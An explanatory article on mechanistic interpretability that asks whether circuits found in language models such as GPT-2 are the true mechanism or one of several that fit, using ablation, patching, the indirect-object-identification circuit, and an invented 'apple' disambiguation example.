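# Are the circuits found in neural networks the true mechanism or one of many that fit?

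## What is a circuit, and what would make one the true one?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output by examining the numbers inside it. They usually explain a particular behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that they say produces it. The idea comes from work on image-recognition networks, where *Zoom In* (Olah, Goh and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms that people can find and read. Researchers have since looked for circuits in language models, at first by hand and later with search programs that take a model and a set of prompts and return a list of parts.

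A circuit found by a search that reproduces the model's answers on its own may be the mechanism the model uses, or it may be one of several descriptions that fit the same evidence. If it is one of several, another search with different prompts or settings could return a different circuit that fits just as well. Researchers tend to write about "the" circuit for a task, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this assumes a single stable circuit for each pairing of model and task. Whether that assumption is correct is partly an empirical question and partly depends on what "the true circuit" means.

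### The model as a graph

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of this research uses, has twelve layers. Activations are the numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

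Each layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between tokens. It assigns a weight to each earlier position, reads from the positions with high weights (it "attends" to them) and writes the result at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a block of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. Heads and MLP layers pass information to each other through what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At each token position, this is a running total of the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

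Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 can still read what a head in layer 2 wrote, unless something in between cancels it. We can therefore draw a direct connection from any component to any later one. The result is the computational graph, with components as nodes and the connections that carry information between them as edges.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal definition in which the network is a graph $G = (V, E)$ and a circuit is a subgraph $S = (V_S, E_S)$ with at least one path from inputs to outputs. A great many subgraphs that explain nothing meet this definition. To count as an explanation, a subgraph also needs a claim about behaviour, and papers differ on what that claim is. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for" a behaviour.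 Bayat Makou and colleagues ask only for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. A subgraph could easily meet this second criterion without being the part responsible for the behaviour.

The researcher also chooses the size of the nodes, which can be whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, or features (directions in activation space that each stand for one concept). GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so even a researcher who considers only heads has $2^{144}$ subsets to choose from, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

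### Ablation and patching

To see what a circuit does by itself, researchers run the whole model but cancel the contribution of everything outside the circuit. Cancelling a contribution is called ablation. In symbols, the output of circuit $C$ on prompt $x$ is

$$C(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a}) \text{ for every } a \notin C),$$

where $M$ is the model, $a$ is an activation, $\tilde{a}$ is its replacement, and $do$ is the notation of causal inference for setting a value by force. Everything then hangs on the choice of $\tilde{a}$. Take a head that contributes the name "Mary" to the output when the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

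- Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This wipes out "Mary" and also anything the head writes on every prompt. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant offset.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many comparison prompts, for instance the same sentence with three unrelated names. The average holds no trace of Mary in particular, but it still carries the information that a name belongs here.
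- Resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other prompt, say "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to".

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) emphasizes that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the comparison prompts. When the task is to predict a name, a circuit that works under mean ablation needs only the components that determine which name comes next, while one that works under zero ablation must also include the components that determine that the next word is a name. The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

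Patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for each layer. If the saved run had instead used an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would have found the parts that track the language of the prompt. A patching result therefore depends on which two prompts are compared, and patching doesn't detect parts that respond the same way to both.

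Resampling ablation is patching in one direction, called "noising". The researcher puts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt and looks for what breaks, which tests whether a part is necessary. In "denoising", the researcher puts original activations into a run on the altered prompt and looks for what restores the answer, which tests whether a part is sufficient. The two tests can disagree, for example when a component C passes on the answer if either A or B supplies it. Noising A alone doesn't change the answer, because B still supplies it, so A looks unnecessary. Denoising A alone restores the answer, so A looks sufficient. If C needs both A and B, the results reverse.

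### The standard case

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues proposed for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task, for example as the test case in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

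A simple algorithm could solve the task by finding all the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting what is left. To see whether the model does something like this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which alters only the direct contribution of one head to a chosen target. They found the heads that most affect the logits, then the heads that feed into those, and so on. This process identified 26 heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

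| Class | Heads | Role in the published account |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repeated name by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
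| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, lowering the right answer's score |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

Two of these classes fit poorly with the simple algorithm. The negative name movers work against the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why, perhaps as a hedge to lower the model's loss when it is wrong. The researchers discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

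The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% of the model because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and include each head only at the positions where it matters. They also left every MLP layer in place, so "the circuit alone" means these heads plus all the MLP layers.

With every other head mean-ablated, the 26-head circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. This gives the reported faithfulness of 87%, where faithfulness means how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output under a stated ablation and measure. Miller and colleagues found that this figure changes a good deal with the ablation method, which makes it less reliable than it looks. High faithfulness is also not unique to these 26 heads, since a 13-head circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled as a baseline came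 within 0.1 of the full model.

### What there is to be uncertain about

Researchers face this uncertainty even though they have every weight of GPT-2 small, can compute every activation on any prompt, and can repeat a run as often as they like. A biologist studying a brain has nothing comparable. Elhage and colleagues compare the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the programmer has all the machine code but not the readable source. In a sense the weights already explain everything the model does, but nobody can understand them in that form. Researchers therefore need a simplified description, and the open question is which one is right.

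Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine which axes are meaningful, so the interpreter has to argue for a choice.

"Right" needs a standard, and the phrase "ground truth" covers at least four.

One standard is the planted circuit, where someone builds a network to run a known algorithm and a search method succeeds if it finds what the builder put there. The right answer can be ambiguous even under this standard, which seems the cleanest available. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that a compiler called Tracr had produced from a short program that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries the input to an attention head, which uses only the position of each token from it.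 Positions are the same for every input, so resampling ablation leaves them intact and the edge can be removed. Zero ablation destroys them, so the edge has to stay. The two ablation methods therefore give different circuits, both defensible, even though the builder knew the program exactly.

"The true circuit" could instead mean every part that causally influences the behaviour. This standard includes the negative name movers, since removing them changes the output, and all parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues' requirement that a circuit be complete is close to this standard. They imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either succeeds. One circuit is enough to match the model's output, but an account that omits the other leaves out half of the mechanism. This standard is hard to apply because influence comes in degrees. Many components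 change the logits slightly, so somebody has to choose a cutoff for which ones to include.

A stricter reader may want the true circuit to be the unique smallest part of the network that is sufficient for the behaviour. Most people probably picture this when they hear that researchers have found "the circuit". It is the easiest of the standards to refute, because it assumes there is only one such part, and the side-by-side model has two of equal size. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically claim only to have found a set of components that suffices, not the smallest one.

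The remaining standard is that the right description correctly predicts what the model will do on new inputs and under new interventions. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this test. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening that names both people and the part where John hands something over, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the share was 0.4%. This is a modest success for the account. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of the trick without the circuit, and that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

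These standards can lead to different answers for the same network. In the side-by-side model, both circuits have causal influence, but either one alone qualifies as the smallest sufficient part. A description that mentions only one circuit correctly predicts the model's output on every ordinary prompt, but fails if someone ablates that circuit.

### Identifiability

In statistics, a parameter $\theta$ is identifiable if different values of it always imply different distributions of data, so that $P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2}$ only when $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. Suppose the data depend on two quantities $a$ and $b$ only through their sum. Then $a = 2, b = 3$ and $a = 1, b = 4$ fit equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable when exactly one candidate satisfies the stated criteria.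 A circuit could therefore be identifiable under a demanding set of tests but not under a lax one.

Researchers can still learn something when they can't identify a single explanation. In the example, the sum is 5 whichever pair is correct. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish an equivalence class, and any claim that is true under every hypothesis in the class is safe. The size of the class depends on what the researcher can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

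They also graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be taken as stronger than the evidence allowed. One recurring pattern was to show that a set of parts affects the output and then report finding "the" circuit. The proportion is rough because they read verbs such as "encodes" in a strong sense that the papers' writers may not have intended.

Méloux and colleagues take a full explanation to have two components, where in the network the computation happens and what algorithm it follows, so we can ask whether a circuit is unique in either respect. In the IOI case, the location is the list of 26 heads, and the algorithm is "discard the repeated name and output the other". Identifying one component does not necessarily identify the other. After locating the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues still had to ask whether those heads pass on the repeated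 name itself or the position at which it first occurred. They patched in activations from sentences that changed only one of the two, and found that the heads pass on both but that position has the larger effect.

Two explanations can therefore conflict over which algorithm the network uses, or over where in the network that algorithm runs. They do not conflict merely because one is more detailed or because they explain different behaviours. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as rivals only when they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network.

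## Which internal pathways does a word like "apple" set off?

The word "apple" can refer to a fruit or a company, and a language model has to determine which from the spelling and the surrounding words. Several parts of the model can contribute, so different searches for the circuit may return different answers. The model may handle different prompts in different ways, it may use several pathways at once on the same prompt, or researchers may have described a single pathway in several ways. Only the second case is redundancy, and each case takes a different experiment to detect.

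### From token to reading

GPT-2 receives "apple" as a single token rather than as five letters. Its vocabulary has separate tokens for "apple" and "Apple", and for each with a space in front, so the word can enter the model in four forms. Each form has its own learned starting vector, or embedding. Nothing in the model's design marks the four as the same word, so any similarity between their vectors comes from training.

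The embedding of "Apple" is the same vector in "Apple shares fell" and "Apple pie". GPT-2's attention heads can't attend to later positions, so the activations at "Apple" stay identical in the two phrases through the last layer. Context can only make a difference from "shares" or "pie" onwards, where heads can attend back to "Apple" and combine the two words. In "She peeled the apple", "peeled" comes first, so the activations at "apple" can already represent the fruit.

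The word "apple" may activate various features. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, lists one that responds to "apple" after the first layer of GPT-2 small. It is active on about 0.008% of tokens. The ten tokens it promotes most include " cider", " juice" and " pie", which relate to the fruit, and "baum" and "jack", which presumably complete the surname Applebaum and the drink applejack. The feature therefore seems to combine the fruit meaning with the spelling. None of the ten is obviously related to the company Apple. A model that can write about Apple's share price must represent the company somehow, perhaps through features in later layers, where more context is available.

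### An invented example

Suppose a model reads "Apple shares fell", and we measure its margin for the company reading: the logit of a next word that fits the company minus the logit of one that fits the fruit. The numbers that follow are made up. One pathway starts from the context word "shares" and adds 3 to the margin. Another starts from the capital letter and also adds 3. Everything else in the model subtracts 1. The margin is

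$$3 + 3 - 1 = 5,$$

so the model favours the company. Removing the context pathway leaves 2, and so does removing the capital-letter pathway. Removing both leaves −1, and the model switches to the fruit.

If the only test is whether a pathway gives the right reading of "apple", the context pathway and the capital-letter pathway are each sufficient, and neither is necessary. One researcher could find the context pathway, confirm that it works without the other, and publish it as the circuit. Another could do the same with the capital-letter pathway, and the two circuits would pass the same test with no parts in common.

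The two circuits look worse if the size of the margin counts, because each alone keeps only 2 of the original 5, or 40%. A researcher who insists on 80% would reject both and accept only the circuit that contains both pathways, so the stricter test leaves a single answer. The percentage also depends on the baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the common formula

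$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the margin, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated that a circuit could include. If the two pathways are the only candidates, the empty circuit lacks both and has a margin of −1. Each pathway alone then scores $(2+1)/(5+1)$, or 50%. Nothing about the model has changed between the two figures.

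Other prompts can separate the pathways. Suppose "pie" adds −3, because it points to the fruit as strongly as "shares" points to the company.

| Prompt | Context word | Capital letter | Everything else | Margin for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple shares fell | +3 | +3 | −1 | 5 |
| apple shares fell | +3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Apple pie | −3 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| apple pie | −3 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

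The full model gives the sensible meaning for all four phrases. So does a circuit with only the context pathway, with margins of 2, 2, −4 and −4. A circuit with only the capital-letter pathway correctly gives 2 on "Apple shares fell", but it also gives 2 on "Apple pie", wrongly indicating the company, and −1 on "apple shares fell", wrongly indicating the fruit. The context circuit still isn't the whole mechanism, because it can't explain why the full model's margin is 3 higher for "Apple pie" than for "apple pie".

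Real models are less tidy than this example. "Apple" and "apple" are different tokens with different embeddings, so changing the capitalization could alter more than one pathway. The pathways' contributions need not add up, and later components may make up for a missing one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. But the example shows what to look for in the measurements: whether circuits change with the prompt, whether parts of the model can stand in for each other on one prompt, and whether two descriptions refer to the same parts.

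### Different prompts, different circuits

Rai and colleagues tested how well a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. Their four tasks were IOI, recalling which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, such as IOI prompts with three people instead of two, or with "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. For each variant, they ran the same search on 600 prompts, kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores, and tested the resulting circuit on 200 new prompts. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but didn't test the smaller or weaker models on tasks those models couldn't do.

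They then tested each circuit on the variants that differed in one respect from the variant it came from. A transfer failed if the circuit performed worse than the new variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither direction for 7.

Those seven pairs are the best evidence in the study for different mechanisms within one task. In GPT-2, the circuit for "Person X" prompts had a faithfulness of 83% on its own prompts, while the circuit for ordinary names had 56% on them. On prompts with ordinary names, the ordinary-name circuit had 73% and the "Person X" circuit had 60%. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret, because the circuit that works on both variants may contain the other variant's mechanism plus something extra, or the two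 mechanisms may partly overlap. In the invented example, the context circuit works on both "Apple shares fell" and "apple shares fell", while the capital-letter circuit works only on the first.

Some of the differences also come from the search itself. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts of a single variant in half and searched each half separately, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 73% of their edges. The seven pairs that failed both ways had overlaps between 0.30 and 0.48, compared with 0.026 for two random circuits of this size. So the failing pairs differ more than two runs on the same variant do, but they still overlap far more than random circuits would. The search also doesn't always find the best circuit for its own prompts. In GPT-2, a circuit from IOI prompts with only one order of names scored 0.85 on a set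 that pooled both orders, higher than the 0.73 scored by the circuit from the pooled set. The allowance for chance covers the choice of test prompts but not variation in the search, so the count of 43 successful transfers is approximate.

Conversely, one circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama using an equal mix of addition and box prompts. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, worse than the ablated baseline, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the specialised circuits on their own tasks (0.92 and 0.60). About 15% of its edges came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, and 28% from both. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model has one mechanism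 for both tasks. The mixture doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both tasks. With a cruder search method, the resulting circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

The same could happen with "apple". If the only clue is a context word in half the prompts and a capital letter in the other half, a search over all of them could return both pathways, even though no single prompt needs both. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the prompts by which edges matter for each one before searching. In the seven clearest cases, this mostly put the two variants in separate groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were no more clearly specialized than circuits from random groups.

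In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) go further and trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They start from the components that contribute directly to the right answer. For each attention head among them, they look for the contributions from earlier components that made the head attend where it did, and remove these one after another until the head's attention drops below a threshold. They then repeat this for the components that made those contributions. They applied the method to 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two orders of names, and grouped the circuits by overlap.

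GPT-2's circuits split cleanly by whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped by wording instead, and Gemma-2 2B's followed neither pattern clearly. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already noted subtle differences between GPT-2's circuits for the two name orders. Wang and colleagues gave a single list of 26 heads for both orders.

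Head 9.9, one of the name movers in that list, appears in GPT-2's circuits for both orders, but it receives different information in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 9.9 uses that signal to find the name. When the answer is the first name, that signal doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. We would count one mechanism here if we listed only the heads, but two if we listed the signals between them. The groups in the data also became more distinct as Franco and colleagues went from comparing heads to comparing edges and then individual signals.

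A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. The grouping by name order doesn't depend on them, so it is more reliable. Their procedure also stops at the first set of contributions large enough to account for a head's attention, so it doesn't test whether another set would have done as well on the same prompt.

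### Several pathways on one prompt

To test whether different parts of a model can do the same job on a single prompt, researchers have to try many combinations of parts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint, does this exhaustively for small groups of neurons. It starts from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked whether such a change needs the whole group, or whether other neurons could cause it too.

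The test questions take two steps to answer. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations at the last token with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". The answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar". Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

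| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| All 12 neurons together flip the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Two subsets with no neuron in common each flip it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips it | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |

Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer, so the selected groups matter. But flipping an answer rarely takes all 12 selected neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases either of two separate parts of the group could do it alone.

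These 17 cases don't quite show that the model has two ways to get the right answer. In "Apple shares fell", the two pathways are redundant, so removing either one doesn't flip the reading. If everything else subtracted 4 instead of 1, the margin would be 2, and removing either pathway would flip the reading to the fruit. There would then be two separate ways to overturn the answer, even though neither pathway could produce it alone. Yavuz's patching also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, because it typically raises the logit of "Simba" as well as lowering that of "Scar". Each subset that flips the answer is therefore sufficient to produce "Simba", but this kind of redundancy needn't exist in how the model arrives at "Scar". Some of the effect isn't specific to "Simba", since activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin.

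The changed example also fits a pattern that Yavuz noticed. Separate subsets of neurons could each flip the answer on 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original margin was below 4, but on only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. We would expect this if the neurons' effects roughly add up, as they did here. Two separate subsets can then each flip the answer only if their combined effect is more than twice the margin, which is easier when the margin is small. An unconfident model might therefore appear to have many alternative circuits simply because its answer is easy to overturn. Yavuz labels the pattern exploratory. The cutoff of 4 was chosen after seeing the first model's results, and the questions with small margins may also differ from the rest in other ways.

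An earlier experiment in the same preprint shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying information specific to the question. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and picked 12 neurons based on the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions, and in 8 of the 10 questions, two separate subsets could each produce at least half of it. But resampling, which replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, had almost no effect because the activations were nearly the same on every question. Zeroing had removed a constant signal that the model relied on. Finding separate subsets with the same effect therefore doesn't establish parallel pathways for a particular piece of information.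 A researcher would also have to show that the neurons carry that information, for instance by resampling.

One of the two-step questions asks for the first name of the person who co-founded Apple with Steve Wozniak and went on to run it. The intermediate step is "Jobs" and the answer is "Steve". Qwen3-1.7B normally answers "Steve Jobs", and it still did so after Yavuz patched all 12 selected neurons. This was the only one of that model's 11 questions where the patch failed, and patching smaller subsets didn't flip the answer either. Zeroing a different group of 12 neurons did change the answer, to "Jobs". A researcher who had tried only the patch might have concluded that no small group of neurons matters here. The question also contains the word "Steve", so the model could perhaps copy the answer from the prompt without using what it knows about Apple. Yavuz didn't test this, and the interventions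 at the last token leave all earlier positions unchanged.

These results cover only small models, at most 11 questions for each, and 12 neurons that Yavuz chose mainly because they matter individually. Neurons outside the group could offer further alternatives, and the selection could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

### One pathway, several descriptions

Two circuits can also look different because researchers have described the same computation in different units. The capital-letter pathway in "Apple shares fell" might appear as two attention heads in one paper, as a "proper noun" feature in another, and as a few dozen neurons in a third. These descriptions would conflict only if they led to different predictions.

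For the IOI task, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* compared a circuit of learned features with the published circuit of attention heads. The two agree closely, so it is reasonable to treat them as two descriptions of the same mechanism. The features that carry the name to the output come from name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9, and other features match the S-inhibition, induction and previous token heads in a similar way. A few of the heads involved, such as 7.6, are not among the 26 in the published circuit.

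The case is weaker when two descriptions merely perform equally well. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between verb forms almost perfectly, so a circuit made of neurons can be about as small as one made of the learned features that many researchers had thought necessary. They also found neurons for the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, much as earlier work had found learned features for these steps in a different model. But equal size and faithfulness don't prove that the neurons and features describe the same computation. To show that, a researcher would have to ablate the neurons and check that the matching features change as expected.

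Even a single unit can have more than one description. Franco and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and their method split the embedding of "Dallas" into signals in two ways. One signal responds to the name itself, and the other captures slightly different uses of it. Neuronpedia likewise lists two automatic explanations for its "apple" feature: "words related to apples" and "instances of the word 'apple' in various contexts". Both fit a sentence about eating an apple, but the first predicts that the feature also responds to "cider", while the second predicts that it responds in "apple shares fell".

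## Why can sampled inputs fail to single out one circuit?

Researchers search for a circuit and test it on a finite set of prompts, often a few hundred or a few thousand. Two circuits may give the same outputs on all of these prompts but different outputs on others. They may also compute the same thing in different places, in which case testing more prompts won't distinguish them.

### Counting circuits and test results

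Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in a common version of GPT-2 small's computational graph. Each of the 12 layers reads from the token embeddings and from the 13 components (12 attention heads and one MLP layer) in every earlier layer. If we number the layers $b = 0$ to $11$, that makes $1 + 13b$ sources. This graph gives each head three separate inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies, so the heads in layer $b$ receive $36(1 + 13b)$ edges. The layer's MLP receives $13 + 13b$, because it also reads from the heads beside it, and the final output reads from all 157 sources. The total is

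$$\sum_{b=0}^{11} \big[36(1+13b) + (13+13b)\big] + 157 = 32{,}491.$$

A circuit can include or omit each edge, so a graph with 32,491 edges has $2^{32{,}491}$ subgraphs, or about $10^{9{,}781}$. If a researcher ran every subgraph on 1,000 prompts and recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, there would be $2^{1{,}000}$ possible patterns of results, or about $10^{301}$. At least one pattern must therefore be shared by at least $2^{31{,}491}$ subgraphs, or about $10^{9{,}480}$. Considering only small circuits doesn't avoid the problem, since about $10^{1{,}937}$ subgraphs have exactly 1,000 edges.

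This counting doesn't show that many subgraphs share the full model's pattern, and it would hold even if only the full model produced that pattern. The pattern that many subgraphs share could instead come from broken ones, for example if they all output the same token whatever the prompt. Random subgraphs do seem to be mostly broken. In *Query Circuits* (2025), randomly constructed circuits had faithfulness scores of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Finding out how many subgraphs match the full model requires testing them all, which is feasible only in tiny networks like the ones that Méloux and colleagues trained on the logical function XOR.

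The argument also works only if the test has fewer possible results than there are subgraphs. With 32,491 prompts, there are as many possible patterns of results as subgraphs, so no two subgraphs have to agree. If the researcher records the margin of each answer on a scale with 100 levels, 1,000 prompts allow $10^{2{,}000}$ different results, which is more than the number of 1,000-edge subgraphs. Circuits may still agree on tests this large or this fine, but counting alone doesn't guarantee it.

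### Directions the inputs never reach

Different circuits can give the same outputs on a large test if the inputs don't vary in ways that would distinguish the circuits. Suppose three components each produce one number, and a readout takes a weighted sum of the three. A readout with weights (1, 1, 0) adds the first two numbers and ignores the third. A readout with weights (0, 0, 1) uses only the third.

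| Activation | Output of readout (1, 1, 0) | Output of readout (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), sampled | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1), sampled | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 2), new | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1), new | 2 | 1 |

The two readouts use different components but give the same outputs on both sampled activations. Testing (1, 1, 2) doesn't help, because it is the sum of the sampled activations and both readouts are linear. The readouts also agree on every other linear combination of the two, so testing a thousand of them would add no information. The readouts give different outputs on (1, 1, 1), which is not a linear combination of the sampled activations.

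The number of prompts matters less than the number of independent directions in which their activations vary. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions at each token position, and thousands of prompts generated from a few templates may produce activations that vary within only a small part of that space.

Some directions may also be unreachable by any input. If the earlier layers always make the third number equal to the sum of the first two, then (1, 1, 1) never occurs, and the two readouts agree on every possible input. A researcher could still distinguish the two by patching in (1, 1, 1).

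In a real model, researchers already have the weights, so they don't need to infer GPT-2's readout from examples, but they still don't know which components a circuit can leave out. Suppose the readout is (1, 1, 1) and any positive output counts as the right answer. A circuit with only the first two components outputs 1 on both sampled activations, and so does a circuit with only the third, so both pass. On the activation (−1, 0, 2), the full model outputs 1, the first circuit outputs −1, and the second outputs 2. The first circuit therefore fails, and testing on the sampled activations did not reveal this.

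Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a narrow set of inputs can mislead researchers about what a neuron responds to. They ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four collections of text, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages described dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940, and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket or bag. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear and apparently well-supported account of the neuron.

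To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was the ten that activated a neuron most strongly or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets that came from random directions in activation space, so finding a pattern didn't show that a neuron was special.

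Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the collections occupying separate regions of BERT's activation space. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. In another collection, a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the same direction.

The study examines what activates a neuron, and doesn't test circuits or the neuron's effect on the output. But circuit searches depend on their prompts in a similar way. Rai and colleagues point out that the usual procedure takes one dataset and returns one circuit, without checking whether the model processes all the examples the same way.

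Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which helps but can't rule out the problem. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), for instance, the prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. That makes a shared pattern more convincing, but researchers could still misinterpret a neuron that responds strongly in only one kind of text.

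### Parts that can replace each other

A more varied dataset won't separate two circuits that give the same output on every possible input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has a small example, similar to the side-by-side model Wang and colleagues imagined. The input X is either 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. Under zero ablation, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the model on both inputs, and {A} and {B} tie for the smallest.

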